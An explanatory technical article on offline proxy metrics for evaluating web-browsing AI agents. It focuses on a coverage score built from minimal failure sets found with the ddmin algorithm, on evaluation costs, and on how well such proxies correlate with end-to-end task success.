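# Offline proxy measures for evaluating AI agents: when cheap coverage scores predict task success

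## What agent evaluation costs and what a proxy replaces

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating software step by step, such as by reading a web page, clicking a button, and reading the page again. The direct way to measure an agent is end-to-end evaluation. The evaluator has the agent work on a set of tasks in their environment, running each task until it ends, and calculates the share it completes, called the success rate. Because these runs are slow and costly, researchers have looked for offline proxies, which are scores they can compute from stored records, without running the environment, and use in place of the success rate.

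### One web task, step by step

WorkArena is a benchmark of routine office work on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use to run their IT departments. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Japanese company NEC, gives an example in which the agent has to create a change request with the short description "Network issue". The agent's first command, fill('a196', 'CHG0000013'), types a request number into the page element with the identifier a196. It then fills in element a671 and clicks element a340. The page may change after each command, so the agent has to read it again before choosing the next one.

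Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write this loop in standard notation. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which is only a partial view of what the computer is doing, and picks an action aₜ:

aₜ ∼ π(· | oₜ, i)

Here i is the user's instruction and π is the policy, the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent sees. The sign ∼ means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same page can lead to different clicks on different attempts. In the agents discussed here, π is a language model, called the policy model. Most agents also give it a memory of earlier steps. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on to the end.

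The policy model usually reads text. A website describes each page in HTML, a markup language built from elements. An element has a tag that gives its type, and often has attributes and visible text. For example, a button might have the tag "button", an attribute "value" set to "OK", and the text "Submit". The browser uses the HTML to build the document object model (DOM), a tree in which each element is a child of the element that contains it. Browsers also build an accessibility tree for screen readers. It omits much of the layout and lists, in a standard form, mainly the things a user can read or operate.

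WorkArena pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. This length is why researchers are interested in reduction methods, which shorten a page before the policy model reads it. Some are simple programs that delete scripts and styling. Others rank elements by their similarity to the task, or use a second language model to choose which ones to keep.

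### The price of whole runs

Enomoto and colleagues tested which reduction methods make agents faster without making them fail. They tried 11 methods, several at more than one setting, and ran each of the resulting 32 configurations on 33 WorkArena tasks. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the policy model, the runs took 232.4 cumulative hours, or about 13 minutes per configuration per task. Repeating them with MiniMax-M2.5 took another 272.2 hours.

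With the full page as input, one step took 65.7 seconds on average, of which the policy model took 47.3 and the browser and website 18.2. The steps of a task can't run in parallel because each page depends on the previous click. Shortening the page does not always save time. FocusAgent, which has a large language model read the whole page and select elements, took 210.5 seconds per step, 186 of them for the selection. An evaluator has to run even bad configurations in full to learn that they are bad.

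The best public record of what agent evaluation costs in money is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. That averages under two dollars per attempt at a task, but costs vary enormously. The leaderboard's pages for *AssistantBench* and *Online Mind2Web*, two web-task benchmarks, list the cost of every configuration, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the cost ranges for the other benchmarks.

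| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cheapest run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 web research tasks | $2.18 | $779.72 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on live websites | $5.03 | $1,609.92 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | questions needing search and reasoning | $7.80 | $2,829 |

These amounts are upper limits. The maintainers of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) warned on 5 October 2026 that their software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubles the listed cost of the affected rows. They have not yet recalculated those rows. Their figures also ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated input. The models date from 2025 because the site has stopped adding new ones while the team works on measuring reliability.

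*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports times and costs for newer models operating a whole desktop. On OSWorld, an established benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort scored 91.6% for $0.11 per task, or about $32 for all 295 tasks. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at high effort needed 15 minutes and $7.39 per task, or roughly $470 for all 63. A run of GPT-5.4 on CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long tasks, cost about $4,000. Evaluation has become cheap on short tasks but is still expensive on the long ones that separate good agents from each other.

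Agents act partly at random, so a single run per task gives a noisy measurement, and repeating runs multiplies the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running everything in the HAL study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Evaluation can also require human labour. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on live sites and had at least two people judge every trajectory, because the existing automatic judges agreed too poorly with human ones.

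### What a proxy is for

Several methods reduce the cost of evaluation, but they all still require running an agent in a live environment. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) favours tasks that past agents solved about half the time, because these best distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. Hugging Face puts the saving from such filtering at a factor of 2 to 3.5. Aggarwal and colleagues were able to cut OSWorld from 295 tasks to 50 while preserving the ranking of the agents almost perfectly, but they had to keep 52 of the 63 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops a run when further steps are unlikely to change the result.

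An offline proxy lets researchers compare methods without running the agent. Enomoto and colleagues scored reduction methods by coverage, the share of recorded pages on which a method keeps all the entries whose removal had made an agent fail. Scoring their configurations took 48.2 minutes and required no policy model or website. They first needed 2,630 model calls to find out which entries mattered, but they only have to do this once and can reuse the results to test any number of methods.

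Records go out of date, though. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded solutions.

How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is ranking systems, where the proxy can be wrong about every success rate as long as it puts the systems in the right order. Enomoto and colleagues intend coverage for ranking and say that they do not mean it as a direct estimate of task success.

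Estimating an agent's success rate takes more evidence than ranking agents. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know if it will complete 40% of tasks or 80%, and a ranking doesn't provide that information. The company needs a proxy calibrated against real runs, on tasks and systems like the company's.

The most demanding use of a proxy is as a target for optimisation, where a search procedure generates new systems and keeps those that score well. Enomoto and colleagues also do this, using coverage to evolve a program that prunes pages. The search produces systems unlike any on which researchers have checked the proxy, and it selects them for their high scores. If a system can score well and still fail the task, a search is much more likely to find it than a researcher comparing a handful of existing methods. Good agreement between the proxy and task success on those existing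 methods is therefore weaker evidence that the proxy is suitable for optimisation than that it is suitable for ranking.

A proxy that estimates scores accurately does not always rank agents accurately. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately, predicting 14 models' scores on agent benchmarks from 100 short questions, which require calls to the model but no environment. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.09 percentage points, the smallest error on any of the four benchmarks. Yet they identified the better of two models only 78.5% of the time, the worst result of the four, probably because the models' true scores are so close that a small error can reverse their order. Some decisions need neither a full ranking nor a precise estimate. For example, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) looks only for an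 agent that is affordable to deploy and not detectably worse than the best affordable one.

### Comparing a part and comparing the whole

Enomoto and colleagues change only the reduction method and keep the policy model, the tasks and the rest of the agent the same. Any drop in success is therefore due to the shortened page or to chance. Coverage suits this comparison well because it is computed from the component's output and measures whether the shortened page still contains the necessary entries.

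Coverage can't help an evaluator choose between two policy models. It is calculated without running a policy model, so a strong model and a weak one reading the same shortened pages would get the same score. Whole agents differ in their policy model, memory, instructions and scaffold (the surrounding code that feeds the model pages and executes its commands). To compare agents offline, an evaluator has to score their actions. The usual method is step matching, which counts how often an agent's action is the same as the recorded one.

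Component results are also hard to generalize because the parts of an agent interact. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 completed 42.3% of tasks in the SeeAct scaffold and 32.0% in Browser-Use, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% in SeeAct and 40.0% in Browser-Use. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single model. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.6% on OSWorld in the Codex scaffold and 61.8% when called directly, but at medium effort it scored 67.6% in Codex and 75.6% when called directly. A ranking of components made with one policy model may therefore not hold for another, and it needs to be tested there. This is a good reason for the second round of runs with MiniMax-M2.5, even though it was expensive.

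### Three ways to measure agreement

To check a proxy, researchers run several systems end to end, compute the proxy for each, and measure how well the proxy scores agree with the end-to-end results. They mostly report correlation coefficients, which range from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement). Three coefficients are common, and an invented example with four systems shows how they differ.

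| System | Proxy score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 35% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. It is calculated from each system's distance from the average on both measures. The average proxy score is 60 and the average success rate is 30, so A is 30 above average on the proxy and 15 above on success rate. Multiplying the two distances for each system and adding the results gives 450 + 0 + 0 + 800 = 1,250. Dividing this by the largest value the sum could take given the spread of each column, which is 1,300 here, gives r = 0.96.

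Spearman's ρ uses only the systems' ranks. The proxy ranks the systems A, B, C, D, and the success rate ranks them A, C, B, D. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. B and C each differ by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. For comparison, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.66 between step matching and live success for six phone agents.

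Kendall's τ compares systems in pairs. Four systems make six pairs, and the proxy orders five correctly and one incorrectly, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ tends to be lower than the other two measures, but that does not mean the proxy is worse. It is the easiest of the three to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, here 83%.

None of the three accounts for the proxy scores in the table being about twice the success rates. Reading those scores as success rates would give an average error of 30 percentage points. A high correlation can therefore support using a proxy for ranking, but using it to estimate success rates also requires knowing the average error.

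The coefficients also depend heavily on which systems are tested. Removing D, which is so poor that any sensible measure would rank it last, lowers Pearson's r from 0.96 to 0.79, Spearman's ρ from 0.80 to 0.50 and Kendall's τ from 0.67 to 0.33. With or without D, the proxy makes the same single mistake, which would mislead someone choosing between B and C.

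## Building an element-coverage measure from recorded runs

Before coverage existed, researchers tested page-shortening methods offline with target-element recall, the share of recorded steps on which the shortened page still contains the element the recorded user or agent acted on. This measure is easy to compute, but it ignores everything else on the page that an agent needs in order to choose that element. Coverage takes more of the page into account but is much more work to build.

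### Target-element recall

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, had crowdworkers carry out more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. For each step they stored the page and the correct action, which consists of a target element and an operation such as clicking or typing. If Hₛ is the page at step s, tₛ is its target, R(Hₛ) is the shortened page and N is the number of steps, then

target-element recall = |{s : tₛ ∈ R(Hₛ)}| / N

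The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Many methods rank the elements and keep the best k, and researchers then write the measure as Recall@k.

Deng and colleagues measured recall for the element filter in their agent, MindAct. Simple rules first cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580 while keeping 94.7% of the target elements in the training data. A small language model then scored each remaining element against the task and the earlier actions, and passed the top 50 to a larger model, which chose one. The top 50 included the target element 88.9% of the time for new tasks on familiar websites and 85.3% of the time on unfamiliar websites (Recall@50).

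*WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,337 recorded sessions in which one person directs another's browsing by chat. It uses Recall@10 to weigh accuracy against speed. Its filter took 186 milliseconds per page and had 51.9% recall on unfamiliar kinds of sessions, compared with 916 milliseconds and 54.8% for a filter of MindAct's type. *Prune4Web* (2025) also reports recall, with values above 95% for filters that keep only a handful of elements.

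Recall limits how well an agent like MindAct can do, because the larger model can't choose an element that the filter has deleted. This limit is tighter for whole tasks than for single steps. Mind2Web tasks average 7.3 actions, so a filter with 88.9% recall would keep every target in only about 42% of tasks (0.889^7.3) if its errors were independent. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that MindAct's filter significantly worsened results on Mind2Web.

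High recall doesn't guarantee success, though. On familiar websites, the filter kept the right element on 88.9% of steps, but the best version of MindAct chose it on only 55.1%. The larger model therefore chose wrongly on more than a third of the steps where the right element was available. Recall doesn't show whether the model was too weak or the filter had deleted something else it needed.

### When the target survives and the agent still fails

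An element often makes sense only in combination with others. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, note that the text describing an element sometimes belongs to a different element nearby. A filter could keep an empty text box but delete its label. MindAct reduces this risk by also keeping the neighbours of the elements it selects, but this does not change recall.

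Enomoto and colleagues describe a less obvious case from WorkArena's filter-incident-list task, in which the agent has to set up a filter for a list of incidents. The correct action at one step is to choose "assignment_group" in the dropdown menu a1141. The researchers gave the agent a page shortened by a pruning program that they had evolved for WorkArena. The program keeps all dropdown menus, including a1141 and a1176, but deletes class attributes, which websites use mainly for styling. The agent ignored a1141 and clicked a1166, a link with the text "-choose field-".

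Deleting the class attribute of a1176 was alone enough to cause the failure, apparently because the agent needed the class names to tell that a1141 was the menu to use. Methods that keep or delete whole elements, such as FocusAgent, preserved the attribute, and the agent succeeded.

Target-element recall would count this step as a success for the pruning program. A stricter version that also checked for a1176 would too, because the menu is still on the page and has lost only an attribute. To catch the failure, a measure has to include elements other than the target and check which of their parts remain. It's hard to guess from the page alone that a styling attribute on another menu matters. Enomoto and colleagues found that it did by deleting parts of the page and checking whether the agent failed.

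### Removing what the agent says it used

The procedure treats a page as a set of entries. Each entry is a pair (i, attr), where i identifies an element and attr names one piece of information about it: its tag, its text or one of its attributes. If the "Submit" button described earlier has the identifier 42, its three entries are (42, @tag), (42, value) and (42, @text).

Let Hₛ now stand for all the entries on the page at step s of a successful run. For any subset X of them, let f(X) = 1 if removing X makes the task fail, and f(X) = 0 if it doesn't. Any X with f(X) = 1 is a failure set. The minimal failure set is the smallest one:

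X* = arg min |X|, over all X ⊆ Hₛ with f(X) = 1

Finding X* exactly could require running the agent to the end of the task for each of 2^|Hₛ| subsets. A page with 100 entries has about 10³⁰ subsets. Enomoto and colleagues therefore look for an approximation, X̂.

The researchers first collected successful runs. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1) each attempted the 33 WorkArena tasks and 300 WebLINX items. At every step, the researchers recorded the page, the action and the entries the model reported as relevant to its action.

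WebLINX has no live website, so each run is a single predicted action. Enomoto and colleagues count it as a failure if it scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lù and colleagues score a click by how much the chosen element overlaps the recorded one on the screen, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. An action of the wrong type scores zero. For typing into a field, they multiply the overlap by the similarity between the typed and recorded text.

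The researchers then delete all the reported entries from the page and let the agent continue from that step to the end of the task. They do this twice and keep the step only if the agent fails both times, because agents sometimes fail by chance. If an agent had a 20% chance of failing from a given step even with the page intact, it would fail twice in a row 4% of the time. Over the 321 WorkArena steps tested, that would produce about 13 false results, compared with 64 from a single run.

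Starting from the agent's own report narrows the search from the whole page to an average of 6.8 entries on WorkArena and 6.3 on WebLINX, but the procedure can't find an entry that the agent used and didn't report. To check whether this mattered, Enomoto and colleagues repeated the construction on WorkArena, adding entries that two search methods had ranked highly and others close to the element the agent acted on. The resulting measure tracked task success less well than the original. They suggest that, with more entries to choose from, the procedure sometimes chose less informative ones.

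### Shrinking the set with ddmin

An agent that fails without seven entries may have needed only one of them. To identify it, Enomoto and colleagues use ddmin, an algorithm for debugging software. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) demonstrated ddmin on a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. The algorithm cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests, then reduced that line to a single SELECT tag, the tag for a menu, in another 26. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) later applied the idea to machine learning, shortening a model's input while keeping its prediction the same.

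In Mozilla's case, ddmin searched for the smallest part of a page that still caused a crash. For web agents, it searches for the smallest set of deletions that still causes a failure. The version that Enomoto and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Split the deleted entries into two groups.
2. Put one group back on the page and test the agent. If it still fails, the failure doesn't depend on that group, so drop the group and continue with the rest. Otherwise, delete the group again and try the next.
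3. If the agent succeeds whichever group is back on the page, split the entries into twice as many groups, or into single entries if there are too few for that, and repeat.
4. Stop when every group is a single entry and putting any of them back makes the agent succeed.

The original algorithm, described in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, also tests each group by itself. This can shorten the search when a small group is enough to cause the failure.

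To illustrate the algorithm, suppose an agent has to fill in a date field and reports that it used eight entries. Entry 3 is the visible label beside the field, and entry 6 is an attribute of the field that repeats the label. The agent can find the field with either one, and the other six entries make no difference, so it fails only when entries 3 and 6 are both missing.

| Test | Missing entries | Agent | Next move |
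|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | succeeds | Try the other half |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | succeeds | Split into four pairs |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | succeeds | Try the next pair (this repeats test 1) |
| 5 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | succeeds | Try the next pair |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | fails | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 7 | 5, 6 | succeeds | Try the other pair |
| 8 | 3, 4 | succeeds | Split into single entries |
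| 9 | 4, 5, 6 | succeeds | Try the next entry |
| 10 | 3, 5, 6 | fails | Drop 4 |
| 11 | 5, 6 | succeeds | Try the next entry (this repeats test 7) |
| 12 | 3, 6 | fails | Drop 5 |
| 13 | 6 | succeeds | Try the other entry |
| 14 | 3 | succeeds | Stop with {3, 6} |

The search takes 14 tests, or 12 if the program reuses earlier results. Testing every combination of eight entries would take 255 tests. Deleting the entries one at a time would have found nothing, because the agent can always use the other cue.

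The result is 1-minimal, meaning that putting back any single entry makes the failure disappear, but it isn't necessarily the smallest failure set. Suppose that entries 5 and 7 were the two redundant cues and that the agent also failed without entry 1. Test 1, with entries 5 to 8 missing, would now fail, so the algorithm would drop entries 1 to 4 from the search and end with {5, 7}, even though {1} is a smaller failure set.

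The number of tests the algorithm needs depends on how it groups the entries. If both cues in the example had been in the same half, one of the first two tests would have failed and eliminated four entries. Enomoto and colleagues therefore group entries that are close together in the page's DOM tree. They define the distance between two entries as the number of links between their elements in the tree, plus 1, so entries of the same element are at distance 1. In simulations on WorkArena cases, this grouping lowered the average number of tests from 8.82 to 7.43 under conditions that favoured it, and from 8.06 to 7.87 under conditions that favoured random grouping.

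The final sets are small. They average 1.93 entries on WorkArena, where 80% contain a single entry, and 1.50 on WebLINX, where 71% do.

### Replaying steps and judging failures cheaply

On WorkArena, testing a deletion at step s requires first restoring a live website to its state at that step. Enomoto and colleagues do this by replaying the recorded actions in a new browser session. A recorded action such as click('a340') refers to an element by its identifier, but the same element can have a different identifier in the new session. Pages contain timestamps, banners and components that load in varying order.

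The researchers solve this by normalising both versions of the page with about 90 rules, which replace dates, user names and session codes with placeholders and delete elements that are not always present. A program then numbers the remaining elements in order and matches those with the same number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposed rules after comparing pages from different sessions, and the researchers checked that each one removed only differences between sessions. One rule deletes the rows of record lists, which depend on the contents of the database, so the method may have trouble replaying an action on such a row.

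Running the agent to the end of the task for every ddmin test would be slow, so they judge each test by the agent's next action alone. In the earlier stage, with all the reported entries missing, the agent took a wrong action at step s and went on to fail. During ddmin, they show the agent the page with fewer entries missing and count the test as a failure only if the agent repeats that action. Each test needs one model call. WebLINX doesn't need this shortcut, because its runs are only one action long.

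The shortcut can leave a set larger than necessary, because an agent can fail in more than one way. Suppose the agent clicks "Cancel" when entries 1 to 8 are missing, and fills in the wrong field when only entry 3 is missing. Both actions ruin the task, so {3} is a failure set. But the test checks only for the original mistake, so it counts the wrong field as a success. As a result, ddmin keeps whichever other entries have to be missing for the agent to click "Cancel", and a reduction method has to preserve those entries as well to get credit for the page.

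Zeller and Hildebrandt saw the same effect in ordinary software. They fed random characters to the text formatter NROFF and used ddmin to shorten inputs that crashed it. One input of 1,000 characters shrank to 2 when they accepted any crash, but only to 60 when they required the crash to happen at the same place in the program as the original one.

The WorkArena sets may show signs of this. Since 80% of them have one entry and the overall average is 1.93, the rest must average between five and six. The average search started with 6.8 entries, so ddmin probably eliminated very little in these cases. On WebLINX, where the searches started from sets of similar size but did not use the shortcut, the sets with more than one entry average just under three. This comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmarks also differ in their pages and tasks, and WorkArena may contain more redundant cues.

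### From failure sets to a score

A page and its approximate minimal failure set together form an instance. A collection of instances, D, is all that an evaluator needs to score a reduction method R:

Coverage(R) = |{(Hₛ, X̂) ∈ D : X̂ ⊆ R(Hₛ)}| / |D|

A shortened page gets no credit if it is missing any entry of the failure set. In WorkArena's create-user task, the agent has to choose "dd/MM/yyyy" as the date format, and the failure set has four entries: the menu's tag and id attribute, and the option's value and text. A method that keeps the menu but deletes the option's text gets no credit for this page. The rule is strict where cues are redundant, as in the date-field example, because it requires both cues when the agent needs only one.

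A method could get perfect coverage by deleting nothing. Enomoto and colleagues therefore report coverage together with the reduction ratio, the average length of the shortened page relative to the original:

RR(R) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |R(Hₛ)| / |Hₛ|

In this formula, the bars denote length in characters, and the sum runs over all instances. If a method shortens one page from 100,000 characters to 20,000 and another from 400,000 to 40,000, the two ratios are 0.2 and 0.1, and RR is their average, 0.15. The method kept 12% of the combined text, which differs from RR because RR gives long and short pages equal weight. An evaluator who wants to know how much text must be read in total should therefore look at total length as well. A good method has high coverage and a low reduction ratio.

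Few of the recorded steps end up as instances.

| Stage | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 99 | 900 |
| Successful runs | 63 | 329 |
| Steps sampled | 321 | 129 |
| Steps that failed both times without the reported entries | 81 | 44 |
| Final instances | 59 | 42 |

The deletion test causes the largest loss of steps on WorkArena. On 240 of the 321 steps, the agent completed the task at least once without any of the entries it had said it used. It may have reported entries it didn't need, found the same information elsewhere on the page, or made a mistake and corrected it later. Coverage ignores these steps, leaving the quarter of the sample where the deletion seems to have kept the agent from completing the task.

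Coverage is a coarse measure here because there are so few instances. Each instance counts for 1.7 percentage points on WorkArena and 2.4 on WebLINX, so one or two pages can account for a gap of two or three points between methods. Even so, the scores correlate strongly with success rates across the 32 configurations.

### When construction pays for itself

Once the instances exist, scoring is fast.

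| | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end evaluation with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 232.4 hours | 117.0 hours |
| End-to-end evaluation with MiniMax-M2.5 | 272.2 hours | 136.2 hours |
| Coverage | 48.2 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| Speed-up compared with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 290 times | 246 times |

The speed-ups of 290 and 246 times probably leave out the time spent shortening pages. FocusAgent took 105.69 seconds to shorten one WorkArena page. At that rate, shortening 59 pages one at a time at a single setting takes 104 minutes, more than twice the 48.2 minutes given for scoring every configuration. The 48.2 minutes must either exclude shortening or depend on doing much of it in parallel. If pages are shortened one at a time, the shortening times that Enomoto and colleagues give for each method add up to about 10 hours for all 32 configurations. Coverage would then be about 21 times faster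 than end-to-end evaluation. Including the shortening time makes little difference for methods that are simple programs, which shorten a page in a fraction of a second.

Building the instances takes the most compute. The 2,630 model calls for WorkArena averaged 71,000 input tokens, or about 187 million in total. The 1,296 calls for WebLINX averaged 38,000 tokens, or about 49 million in total.

Enomoto and colleagues don't give the construction time in hours, but their other measurements allow a rough estimate. If each of the 2,630 WorkArena calls took as long as an ordinary step with the full page (65.7 seconds, including the browser), construction would have taken 48 hours. Evaluating 32 configurations end to end took 232.4 hours, an average of 7.3 hours each. Scoring a configuration's coverage instead takes about 0.3 hours, including shortening the pages. This saves about 7 hours per configuration,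 so the total time saved matches the construction time after about seven configurations. If the 2,630 calls don't include the original 99 runs, those runs add roughly 22 hours to construction, and the number of configurations needed rises to about ten.

The same reasoning for WebLINX, at 30 seconds per call, gives a break-even point of about three configurations, or five if the 900 original predictions are counted as extra.

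These estimates depend on which methods the evaluator compares. The WorkArena average includes FocusAgent, which makes end-to-end runs very slow. A developer comparing only fast pruning programs, at about 30 seconds per step, would save roughly half as much time per configuration and would need to test about 14 configurations to break even.

Construction and scoring for the whole WorkArena comparison would together have taken about 59 hours under the first set of assumptions, a quarter of the 232.4 hours of end-to-end runs. The time saved grows with each additional policy model, because the same coverage scores apply to all of them. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and MiniMax-M2.5 combined, replacing the end-to-end runs would have cut 504.6 hours to the same 59. A team comparing two or three methods on one website is better off running the agent, whereas an automated search that tries dozens of pruning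 programs will soon save more time than construction takes.

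## Testing whether the measure tracks task success

Coverage is useful only if agents succeed more often with the reduction methods that score well on it. To test this, Enomoto and colleagues compared coverage with success rates from end-to-end runs. The two agree closely across 32 configurations, and no single method accounts for the agreement. This is good evidence that coverage separates strong reduction methods from weak ones, but there is much weaker evidence that it can be used to choose between methods that perform about equally well.

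### The methods and the runs

The comparison covers 11 reduction methods in four families.

| Family | Method | How it shortens the page | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full page | Deletes nothing | 1 |
| Baseline | Random | Keeps k elements chosen at random | 4 |
| Program | Accessibility-tree filter | Keeps elements that appear in the accessibility tree | 1 |
| Program | Evolved program, 60% limit | Applies rules evolved to maximise coverage | 1 |
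| Program | Evolved program, 20% limit | The same, with a stricter length limit | 1 |
| Retrieval | BM25 | Ranks elements by the words they share with the task and earlier actions | 4 |
| Retrieval | Dense retrieval | Ranks elements by similarity of meaning, using a small language model | 4 |
| Retrieval | Fine-tuned retrieval | The same, after training the small model on failure sets | 4 |
| Language model | Query generation | Has a language model write the search query for dense retrieval | 4 |
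| Language model | Prune4Web | Has a language model plan the next action and choose keywords, then scores elements by keyword | 4 |
| Language model | FocusAgent | Has a language model read the whole page and pick k elements | 4 |

Seven methods keep a chosen number of elements, k. The researchers ran each with k set to 10, 50, 100 and 200, which accounts for 28 of the 32 configurations. The evolved programs and the fine-tuned retriever learned from failure sets that the researchers had built from separate runs.

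The researchers ran each configuration on every task twice with each of the two policy models. Neither model had produced any of the runs used to build the failure sets. The researchers averaged the success rates over both models, so each WorkArena rate is based on 132 runs and each WebLINX rate on 1,200 predictions. Averaging reduces noise but could hide a difference between the two models. The WebLINX result applies to single steps, not whole tasks.

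| | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.944 | 0.855 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.889 | 0.707 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.742 | 0.569 |

The 32 configurations form 496 pairs. Ignoring ties, the values of Kendall's τ mean that coverage orders about 87% of them correctly on WorkArena and 78% on WebLINX, leaving about 64 and 107 in the wrong order. Guessing would order half correctly. Some pairs are easy to order. The full page has perfect coverage and the highest success rate, so coverage correctly orders all 31 pairs that include it. Another 42 pairs compare two settings of the same method, where keeping more elements usually helps.

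### What a wrong order costs

Ranking two systems in the wrong order matters little if they are almost equally good. Top-choice regret accounts for this by measuring the success rate of the best system minus that of the system the proxy ranks first. In the invented example with four systems, the proxy ranks A first and A is the best, so regret is zero. Without A, the proxy would rank B first, but B succeeds 30% of the time and C succeeds 35% of the time, so regret would be 5 percentage points.

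Regret across all 32 configurations is zero, but only because coverage ranks the full page first, and we already know without a proxy that deleting nothing is safe. Regret becomes informative when the candidates have to meet a length limit. The table shows success rates on WorkArena with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. For each method, it uses the setting closest in length to the evolved program with the 20% limit.

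| Method | Reduction ratio | Success rate | Points below the evolved program (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.18 | 40.9% | – |
| FocusAgent | 0.22 | 31.8% | 9.1 (0.0 to 19.7) |
| Query generation | 0.20 | 28.8% | 12.1 (1.5 to 24.2) |
| Dense retrieval | 0.26 | 28.8% | 12.1 (−3.0 to 27.3) |
| Prune4Web | 0.10 | 24.2% | 16.7 (4.5 to 30.3) |
| BM25 | 0.24 | 12.1% | 28.8 (13.6 to 45.5) |

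Among these six, a proxy that ranked FocusAgent first would have a regret of 9.1 points, and one that ranked BM25 first would have 28.8. Enomoto and colleagues do not report regret, but anyone with the 32 pairs of scores could calculate it at any length limit.

Regret depends on a single choice, so it says nothing about the rest of the ranking. Robotics researchers use a broader measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced it to check whether a simulator ranks robot control systems in the same order as real trials. Spearman's ρ penalises a swap of neighbours equally whether their success rates differ by 1 point or 40. Pearson's r can change drastically because of small measurement errors when all the systems perform similarly. MMRV weights each mistake by the real difference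 in success:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ|

Here n is the number of systems and S is the success rate. For each system i, the maximum covers only the systems j that the proxy ranks in the wrong order relative to i, and it is zero if there are none. In the example with four systems, the proxy misorders only B and C, whose success rates are 5 points apart. B and C each contribute 5 and the others contribute 0, so MMRV is 10/4 = 2.5 points. A lower MMRV is better. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports MMRV and Pearson's r for eight versions of a robot policy, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports both measures along with Spearman's ρ.

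MMRV also limits regret. If the proxy has a single top choice and that choice is wrong, the chosen system and the truly best system each contribute at least the regret to the sum that MMRV averages. Regret therefore can't exceed n × MMRV / 2. Viola (2026) proves this in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* and shows that a correlation guarantees much less. A Pearson correlation r across n systems can't rule out a loss of any size unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/n. For 32 systems, r would have to exceed about 0.953, and WorkArena's 0.944 falls just short.

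The correlation alone can't show that selecting by coverage gives good choices. That doesn't make bad choices likely, because this worst case is taken over every possible set of results, including many that no real proxy would produce. MMRV would not easily provide a guarantee either, since it would have to be 0.31 points or less to guarantee a regret of at most 5 points among 32 configurations.

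A developer choosing among only some of the systems can also lose more than the results for the full set suggest. In one robot comparison that Viola analysed, choosing the policy with the best simulator result lost nothing when all six policies were candidates, but it lost 36 points in the worst case when only two were. The most a developer could lose with any shortlist is the largest performance gap between two systems that the measure ranks in the wrong order, which is easy to report.

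### Does coverage only measure page length?

A method that deletes less keeps more entries of every kind. This tends to raise its coverage, and it also tends to raise the agent's success rate because the agent has more information. The two scores could therefore rise together even if the entries in the failure sets mattered no more to the task than any others. When methods keep most of the page, even random selection comes close to the coverage of the compute-heavy methods.

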